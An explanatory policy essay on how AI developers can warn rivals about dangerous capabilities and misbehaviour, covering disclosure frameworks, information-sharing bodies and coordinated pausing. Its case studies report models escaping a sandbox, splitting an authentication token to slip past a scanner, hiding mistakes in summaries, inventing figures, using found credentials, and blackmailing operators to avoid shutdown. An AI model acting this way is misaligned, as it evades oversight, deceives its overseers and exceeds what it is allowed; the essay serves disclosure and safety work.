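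Some methods are mainly protective, which makes them safer to share. Guest and Williams recommend sharing work on anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour without making a model better at its tasks. The firewall that caught ROME's unexplained network traffic did a similar job. Guest and Williams also suggest sharing techniques that discourage models from seeking power, and research on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another. The research on interactions especially needs cooperation, because a failure may involve several developers' systems. But if a technique works only on a particular kind of model, explaining it may reveal that the developer has one.

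RAND concedes that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets despite such caution, but argues that a lead of only a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. By the same reasoning, early warnings are more valuable, because a trailing developer could do a lot of harm in the months before it discovers a danger itself.

### When a test becomes a training target

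A good test for a dangerous capability can help someone build that capability. RAND's example is a test of how well a model can assist with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train a model to carry them out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. An automated hacking test already contains the tasks and the scoring program, so a developer can use its scores to train a model to hack better.

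A developer can use the scores to guide its work even if it never trains on the tasks. Suppose it makes ten versions of a model, and a shared test shows that one solves 30% of the hacking tasks while the others solve about 20%. It can keep that version, make ten variants of it and test again. Bucknall and colleagues raise this concern about any quantitative test of a dangerous capability.

Sharing a test adds less danger if the recipient could have made a similar one anyway. Anthropic's rediscovery benchmark uses published software vulnerabilities, so a competent rival could assemble something like it. Biological questions that specialists wrote from unpublished research would be much harder to recreate. The objection to sharing is therefore stronger for tests like the virology one than for tests that use public material.

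A leading developer can share its test results but withhold the questions, as OpenAI did with its Gryphon questions. A trailing developer would then know which danger to look for and could write its own test, but its scores would not be comparable with the leader's. If its questions were harder, a low score might persuade it that a dangerous model was safe. Outsiders also could not check the leader's claim.

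An independent body could solve some of these problems by keeping the questions secret and running them on the trailing developer's model. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that a secure testing environment can keep the test data private. The body would need to limit its feedback, because the developer could otherwise submit one version after another and use the scores as a guide. It might allow one submission per planned release and report only whether the model had crossed a threshold.

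The testers would also need a version of the model without its safeguards, since refusals can hide a capability. Someone could abuse that access to steal or sabotage the model. Companies in the same country might accept a government institute as the tester, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to give its unreleased model to an American institute, and an American developer is just as unlikely to give one to a Chinese institute. Each side could instead test its own models and prove to the other that it had reported the results accurately. Bucknall and colleagues include such verifiable audits among the topics rivals could research together.

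A third option is to share only the process. Developers could compare when they test, how much access they give auditors and who can stop a release. Guest and Williams consider these subjects relatively safe, and RAND prefers non-technical topics such as risk management and incident reporting for the same reason. But developers won't learn what a newly discovered danger looks like by comparing processes. A company may test every model thoroughly before release without thinking to check whether the model will use a password left outside the sandbox.

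In the opening example of the escape, the first company could therefore share more than its process without revealing much that is dangerous. It could tell its rival that the model had used a stray password, describe how the sandbox was set up and suggest searching training logs for similar behaviour. It could withhold the software flaws the model had found and the tools that helped find them. The rival could then build its own version of the test, and a single scenario would be of little use for training a model to hack better. With the virology model, even a few detailed test questions might reveal hazardous knowledge, so the developer would do better to publish the overall result and let an independent body run the test for others.

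## Public disclosure and coordinated disclosure

A developer that has decided what it can safely reveal still has to choose whom to tell first. It can tell everyone at once, which AI developers usually do through the system card released with a new model. Or it can first tell the people who can fix the problem and tell the public later, as the software industry does with security flaws.

### What a rival can learn from a system card

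In the biology section of its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical. A trailing developer can learn this result and imitate some of the test design, such as the 108 questions adapted from ProtocolQA, on which Astra scored 41.4%.

Suppose the trailing developer adapts the same questions and its own model scores 35%, below Astra's score. This wouldn't establish that its model is safer. With only 108 questions, chance alone gives each score a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the two models might be equally capable. The developer's version of the questions may also be easier or harder than OpenAI's.

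Astra scored 63.3% on the 60 Gryphon questions with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as right, so it answered 38 correctly and refused 16. To match the experts' 80%, it would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right. It got 86% of the other 44 right, so it probably knew enough to match the experts, unless the refused questions were much harder. A trailing developer that tests its own model while it still refuses questions could underestimate the model's capabilities just as badly.

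OpenAI withholds the Gryphon questions and the data behind its new Critical-level tests, so another developer can imitate some of the older tests but not the ones that matter most for a stronger model.

Developers also rarely state in a card when they first saw a danger, so a rival can't tell how much of its warning time has already passed. Risk reports can help because they may cover unreleased models, but their public versions can be vaguer than the private ones. The public version of Anthropic's August report, for example, was vaguer about how much its models speed up research.

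### Missing, late and incomplete documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for openness about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle.

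The index measures much more than warnings about danger. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power and how people use their models. IBM is not a leading developer, so its high score doesn't help anyone who wants early notice of a new capability.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents. The developers of 25 of them disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only four agents had their own system cards. A card for the underlying model may not cover what the model does once it has a browser, passwords and several hours to work.

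Developers sometimes publish safety documentation late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, though the promise arguably didn't require it to do so on the day of release. Until Google published the results, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, argues in the article that companies should disclose a capability closer to when they notice it.

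A punctual card still reaches rivals only at release, and a model can misbehave inside the company long before then.

### A sandbox escape that became public after the fix

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes such a case. It involved an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months before publication, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them.

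In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and submitted its entry.

OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the training method in it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of them during an evaluation of the model by another company. The training method had therefore reached a competitor's model before OpenAI published its account of the escape.

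In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after it detected an authentication token, a kind of password, in the model's code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran, so the whole token never appeared in the code the scanner checked. The model stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

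OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

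Competitors can use the post to test whether their own models escape a sandbox when a task seems to require it, and whether their monitors would notice a password split into two halves. But OpenAI published it several weeks after restoring limited access, so competitors heard nothing until both the incidents and the pause were over. OpenAI doesn't date the incidents, so readers can't calculate the full disclosure delay.

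According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI kept its post about these problems off its official social media account because it worried about seeming to promote itself. A developer that wants to warn its competitors should want them to see the warning, though the worry is understandable when the misbehaving model is also impressive.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

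In the next case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that they had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents.

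OpenAI answered on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduces a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also includes six reports on behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, whether or not it causes harm.

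The process starts when any employee flags a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
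| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed time |

The biggest change from July is that OpenAI intends to publish incidents even when it hasn't found the cause or a remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited until it had several cases to report together or a new system card to put them in.

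The six reports describe behaviour that other developers could look for. Two involve summaries that a model writes for itself during a long task, so that it can continue after it runs out of room for the full record. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions based on the reports.

| What OpenAI's models did | What another developer could check |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra model added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages | Whether summaries contain instructions that nobody gave |
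| GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries telling itself to hide mistakes | Whether problems noted in a summary are missing from the final answer |
| A model used access keys that it found exposed in public code, then invented the revenue figures it had failed to obtain | Use of credentials that the user did not supply |
| Models uploaded users' files to public sites, in one case to have something to cite | Unexpected uploads |
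| Agents in separate training runs left one another notes in an internal software store | Messages in storage that several runs share |
| Agents working on a spreadsheet passed it around through a public file host | Whether agents can open the shared files they need |

The notes between training runs harmed nobody, but they matter because a developer normally treats each run as independent evidence of what a model can do. If agents can read each other's answers, some of that evidence is misleading.

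The reports also include some dates, which system cards usually lack. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the Astra model altered its summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI found out on 9 August and disclosed it 38 days later. The main incident with the access keys happened on 15 May. OpenAI discovered it ten days later and disclosed it 114 days after that. Under a limit of 12 business days from discovery, OpenAI would have published the first case about three weeks earlier and the second more than three months earlier.

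The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the uploads to October 2025, well outside OpenAI's six-month period. The date and the period could both be right if OpenAI noticed the upload long after it happened. In that case OpenAI would have needed better monitoring, because a deadline that runs from discovery would not have helped it notice the upload sooner.

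The framework is weakest for the most serious cases. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI told Reuters the summer's Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track with no deadline. OpenAI would have good reasons to take longer over such a case, since other companies may have to secure their systems first. But it could still set a date for a short warning and publish the details later.

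The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide what to publish. The company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Other companies could use such criteria too, since Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported misaligned behaviour months after it happened, according to The Indian Express. Existing rules may not require disclosure either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the posts on the wiki don't clearly fit any category of incident that the European Union's code of practice requires companies to report.

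By November OpenAI was also publishing more about its defences. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system. A trailing developer can copy both precautions without learning anything about how to build a more capable model.

### How the software industry discloses flaws

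Software companies have an established way of deciding who hears about a flaw and when. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually goes like this:

1. A finder, often an independent researcher, discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and starts work on a fix.
3. If the vendor doesn't respond, or the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University often does this job, contacting the vendors and getting them to agree on a timetable.
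4. Everyone keeps the details secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. CERT normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.
5. The vendor releases a patch and the finder or coordinator publishes the details, so that users know why they should install it.

The deadline makes the vendor hurry, because the details will generally come out whether or not the patch is ready. Since 2025, Project Zero has also published the names of the vendor and product and the date the embargo ends, without technical details, about a week after reporting a flaw. OpenAI could do much the same for cases on its slowest track.

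Coordinated disclosure gets harder when several companies share a flaw. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, a flaw in how modern processors predict which instructions they will run next. It affected chips from all three companies, and software updates could reduce the danger but not remove it. The companies kept Spectre secret for seven months, then had to publish a few days early because outsiders had begun to work it out from changes to the Linux operating system. By then Intel had told some customers, but not US government cybersecurity officials.

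### When the flaw is a behaviour

Spectre is a better model for disclosing AI flaws than an ordinary software bug, because misbehaviour in an AI system also has no simple patch and may appear in several companies' products. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that text strings designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models could also work on closed ones.

The first steps need little change. The finder can report a behaviour privately, and the developer can try to reproduce it. Developers can also act as finders for one another. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, for example, the two companies exchanged results before publishing them.

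Reproducing a behaviour takes more work than reproducing a bug, because a model may misbehave only occasionally. If it does so in a fraction *r* of tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tasks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A tester must run about 3/*r* tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

A developer that warns others about a behaviour should say how often it saw the behaviour and how it detected it, or recipients may stop looking too soon. OpenAI reported that its monitor found summaries that hid mistakes in 2.15% of its checks while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. Another developer whose model behaved like Sol would need to check about 140 summaries for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If its model behaved like Astra, it would need to check about 1,100, and it would have a 76% chance of finding none in the first 100.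 These figures assume that its monitor never misses a case.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. A software company can rerun the old attack to confirm that it fails, but an AI developer has to show that a rare behaviour has become rarer. Retraining can also take months. In the meantime, the developer can change the system around the model, for example by cutting off internet access or adding a monitor. OpenAI added a monitor after the incidents described in its July post, and cut off internet access during training after the Hugging Face breach.

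An embargo also can't last until there is a patch, since there may never be one. It would be more sensible for the finder to give other developers a fixed time to test their own models and tighten their safeguards, and then publish. For open-weight models, the embargo should end before the weights are released, because the developer can't send a fix to every downloaded copy. A finder that doesn't know a rival's release date would therefore have to keep the embargo short.

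It's also unclear who should be told during an embargo. A browser bug concerns the browser's maker first, but any developer training capable agents might have a model that escapes its sandbox. Telling all of them is close to telling the public. This is acceptable for most behaviours, because a description of the behaviour gives an attacker little help. Secrecy is more useful for a technique that defeats several companies' safeguards, since anyone could use it against models already on sale.

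### Who would coordinate

With a dangerous capability, the people who most need a warning may be outside the AI industry altogether. If a model can help design a pathogen, the developer can restrict the model, but hospitals and companies that make DNA to order also have to prepare. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, written for IAPS, adapted the software process to this problem. In their proposal:

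- Finders, such as the developer or an outside evaluator, report evidence of a dangerous capability. The law might require some reports and leave others voluntary.
- A coordinator collects the reports, decides which are serious and passes those on.
- Defenders, which include US government agencies and private companies, analyse the threat and respond.

The coordinator would be a clearing house. For example, it could notice that two developers had each seen early signs of the same capability, which neither developer could know on its own. The proposal is also meant to keep other developers informed, so a trailing company could benefit if the coordinator trusted it.

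Parts of a coordinated disclosure system for AI exist, but nobody seems to have built a complete one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements that let a US government institute test their models. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acted as both finder and coordinator, choosing which defenders got early access and leaving OpenAI out. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting safety and misalignment incidents to the US government, which suggests that no settled channel existed.

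Researchers have made more progress with flaws in models already in use. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers test early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found before.

Many AI researchers did not know that systems for reporting flaws existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies usually had to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might well have the same weakness.

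That finding rests mainly on public forms and policies, so it could miss private exchanges. A trailing developer outside those exchanges still has a problem, because if a researcher reports a flaw only to OpenAI and OpenAI doesn't share it, nobody else learns of it.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets someone who finds a flaw send the same report to several AI developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, in a format their software can read. The finder first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, in which case FLARE-AI refers them elsewhere. A basic report has six required fields. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which gives attackers less to steal.

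FLARE-AI has a demonstration version, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they consulted mainly North American and European organisations. Its biggest limit is that outsiders can report only what they can see. Outsiders could have used it to warn many developers about the posts on the German wiki, but not about a model that hid its mistakes during training at OpenAI.

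## Information sharing between companies

Only the company training a model can report what the model does during training, and it may tell other developers in confidence what it won't tell the public. The main channel for such sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Before the members signed their agreement in March 2025, their experts and lawyers spent a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

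- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that make a model less safe or secure. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and data poisoning, which means corrupting its training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share details of the attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or operating autonomously.

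The escape in the opening example only partly fits these categories. The model's hacking skill is a capability of concern. Its behavior in leaving the sandbox might count as a vulnerability, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve people attacking a model. A member could probably share information about the escape under the agreement, though it wouldn't have to.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information confidentially, through legal and technical arrangements that the Forum set up to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The Forum lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use the information, including evaluations, safeguards and incident response plans. A member that hears about a rival's new hacking capability may therefore write a test for it, but may not use the details to build the same capability. That restriction would be hard to enforce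 if the member learned only that the capability was worth pursuing.

Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. Both companies were publishing this material anyway, so the notifications probably gave the other companies little extra warning.

### What the members have shared

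The Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in February 2026. Its *Progress Update* states that members had shared the information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it didn't describe any.

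The update doesn't say how many items members shared, which members contributed or how long they waited before sharing a discovery. None of its examples is a warning about a new capability. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, had already called the details of how members use the agreement "unclear", and the update did little to clarify them.

Claude Mythos Preview would have been a good test of the agreement, which clearly covered the model's hacking ability. OpenAI was not among the partners with early access, and there is no public record of whether Anthropic warned OpenAI through the Forum before the April announcement.

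The Forum has good reasons to keep the contents of such warnings secret, but it could publish statistics about them without exposing anyone. For example, it could report that members had shared twelve capability warnings in a year, and that half arrived within 30 days of discovery. Outsiders could then judge whether members learned of capabilities sooner through the channel than they would have from system cards.

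### Who is outside

Several developers of capable models are outside the Forum, including xAI, Cohere, G42, Naver and all the Chinese companies. The Forum said in its February update that it intended to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working to expand the arrangement.

There is no public sign that this pilot has begun. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no announcement of it, and the last new members recorded there were Amazon and Meta, in May 2024. The Forum might have started the pilot without announcing it. Either way, a pilot that begins with other frontier companies would leave most trailing developers waiting, though they have the most to learn from the leaders.

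Members of a small group are more likely to be candid because they know who will read what they send. The Forum also argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a problem and spares them irrelevant material. These are reasons to limit who receives detailed information, such as a working jailbreak, but they matter much less for a short warning about which behaviour to test for.

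### Pooling information against copying

The most specific publicly known use of the channel targets trailing developers. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation of their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

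Each company can see only the requests sent to its own models. Suppose Anthropic finds a group of accounts asking Claude millions of questions in a pattern that suggests an attempt to copy the model. If it describes the pattern to OpenAI and Google, they can look for it in their own traffic. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged information about attackers in this way.

The companies have a commercial motive, because a cheaper imitation can take their customers. A person familiar with American officials' estimates told the newspaper that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars in profit each year. The companies also have a safety motive, because copies may lack the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* repeats this point. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude illicitly. OpenAI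 told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. But none of the three American companies had shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

Making copying harder may lengthen the warning time, but it does nothing to prepare trailing developers for reaching that capability on their own. DeepSeek would still have to learn from public documents that a model might hide its mistakes or escape its sandbox. Accusations of copying also make private warnings less likely, since a company that believes a rival is stealing from it won't want to brief that rival's engineers. Leading developers could still publish the warnings that carry little risk of misuse and keep their methods of detecting copying secret.

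### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct kind of sharing by running their own safety tests on each other's public models. They used the ordinary developer interface, and each company switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their findings on 27 August.

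Anthropic looked for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting shutdown. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with harmful projects, including planning terrorist attacks and developing biological weapons, much more readily than Claude did. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down.

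OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

These comparisons are rough. Each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them, so the tests might favour those models or target weaknesses the company already knew they had. Harmful answers in a simulation also don't show how much a model would really help someone, which depends on whether the answers are correct.

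The exercise was useful for checking claims, because each company learned how its models did on tests it had not written. It was less useful as an early warning, because both companies tested models that were already public. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, after the tests but before the results came out, so some findings were about models it had already replaced. For earlier warning, the companies would have to let each other test unreleased models, which would expose their progress to a close competitor.

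The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. The closest successor may be Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic made freely available in October 2025. It uses one model to hold simulated conversations with the model being tested and a third to grade the results. Any developer can run it on an unreleased model without showing that model to a rival, so in this respect it suits trailing developers better than an exchange between two leaders does.

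### Proposals for wider exchanges

A group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, shortly after news that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests. SAFE would reach many more companies than the Forum does. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the draft principles, under which organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence and quickly notify anyone affected. Reviewers would then examine everything that contributed to the failure, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge. SAFE could publish tests and detection rules based on what they learned, and no single vendor could control the findings.

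SAFE covers near misses more clearly than the Forum's agreement does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody normally publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. SAFE would also apply equally to open and proprietary systems, so makers of open-weight models could benefit.

In August SAFE was still a proposal, and its backers were inviting others to help write the rules. How useful it would be as an early warning depends on whether leading developers would report what happens during training. Otherwise, its reports would mainly cover agents already in use, whose developers might have known about a problem for months. With so many participants, SAFE would also need a way to restrict access to the most dangerous details.

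Another proposal is an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Such centres exist in many industries, including banking, where one has operated since 1999. They collect reports of attacks from member companies, analyse them and send warnings, often without naming the victim. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI centre to share information about security threats across critical infrastructure. One purpose, according to the Hindustan Times, was to help companies respond to distillation.

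*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 20 experts and leaders, followed by a workshop. Participants ranked better systems for sharing threat information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This shows that well-placed people think the existing channels are inadequate, but it doesn't show that a new centre would fix them. A centre focused on attackers would help a hospital or power company defend itself, but it might never hear about a model that misbehaved during training with no attacker involved.

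### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

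None of the three companies appears to have announced the launch of SAFA, although some headlines from that month suggest that they had already reached an agreement. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that their collaboration had been active for several weeks. This referred to joint work on safety, and OpenAI's confirmation described a body that did not yet exist. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date, and on 28 September Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, still described SAFA as a plan.

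Accounts also differ on who might lead the body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same original report, lists him among several candidates and adds that the companies had not formally approached some of them.

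According to that summary, SAFA would support outside testing before release, approve auditors and turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific requirements. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, which could make companies' reports easier to compare. But the rules would help trailing developers only if SAFA shared what it learned, and it's unclear whether it would.

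American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. By contrast, the three AI companies plan to start SAFA without government oversight, after the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA could make demands only of companies that chose to join, unless a law or large customers required others to follow its standards.

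Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". Companies like his have reason to worry, because a standard written by three leading developers could impose costs that smaller rivals can't afford. SAFA could answer part of this criticism by giving trailing developers a say in the rules and sending them its safety warnings whether or not they joined.

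### Coordinated pausing

All of these arrangements leave each company free to decide what to do with a warning. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one developer's alarming test result would require a response from the others. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain work, such as training larger models of the same kind or releasing the model.
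3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

To see how this changes a developer's incentives, suppose company A is four months ahead of company B. Company A finds a dangerous capability and needs three months to make its model safe.

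| What happens | A's lead afterwards | When B reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses alone | 1 month | 4 months after A's discovery |
| Both pause | 4 months | 7 months after A's discovery |
| A hides the result and nobody pauses | 4 months | 4 months after A's discovery |

If A discloses the result honestly and has to pause alone, it loses most of its lead. If A and B pause together, A keeps its lead and defenders get three more months before B's model poses the same danger. But A still loses three months of progress and possibly sales. It could avoid that loss by hiding the result, or by testing so weakly that it never finds the capability.

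B has even less reason to cooperate, because it could gain three months by continuing to work while A pauses. It might still agree in advance if it feared the danger or expected to need the same protection later. Companies outside the scheme make agreement harder. If company C starts one month behind B and keeps working while B pauses, it will be two months ahead of B when the pause ends. A long pause would therefore need to include nearly every company close to the frontier.

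Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand on when they will pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The auditor in the third version would make it harder for A to hide a bad result or run weak tests. Parts of this arrangement may soon exist. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators such as METR work inside frontier companies with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator inside several companies could notice a danger at one and tell the others which tests to run. But its contracts would have to allow this, and METR's experience of redactions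 at Anthropic suggests that a company might resist.

So far, companies have mostly acted alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no agreement required its rivals to pause related work.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by their overall effect on competition. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation.

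Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful in a particular industry. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

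Sharing information about dangers is usually much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that policy a useful model for AI, but points out that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Applying the same distinction to the kinds of information in this field gives a rough ranking:

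| What companies share or agree on | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, attackers' methods and defences | Low, because it resembles the sharing covered by the 2014 policy |
| Descriptions of misbehaviour and tests for it | Low, if they leave out product plans |
| Capabilities of an unreleased model | Moderate, because they may reveal a company's plans |
| Release dates | High |
| A joint pause or slowdown | Highest |

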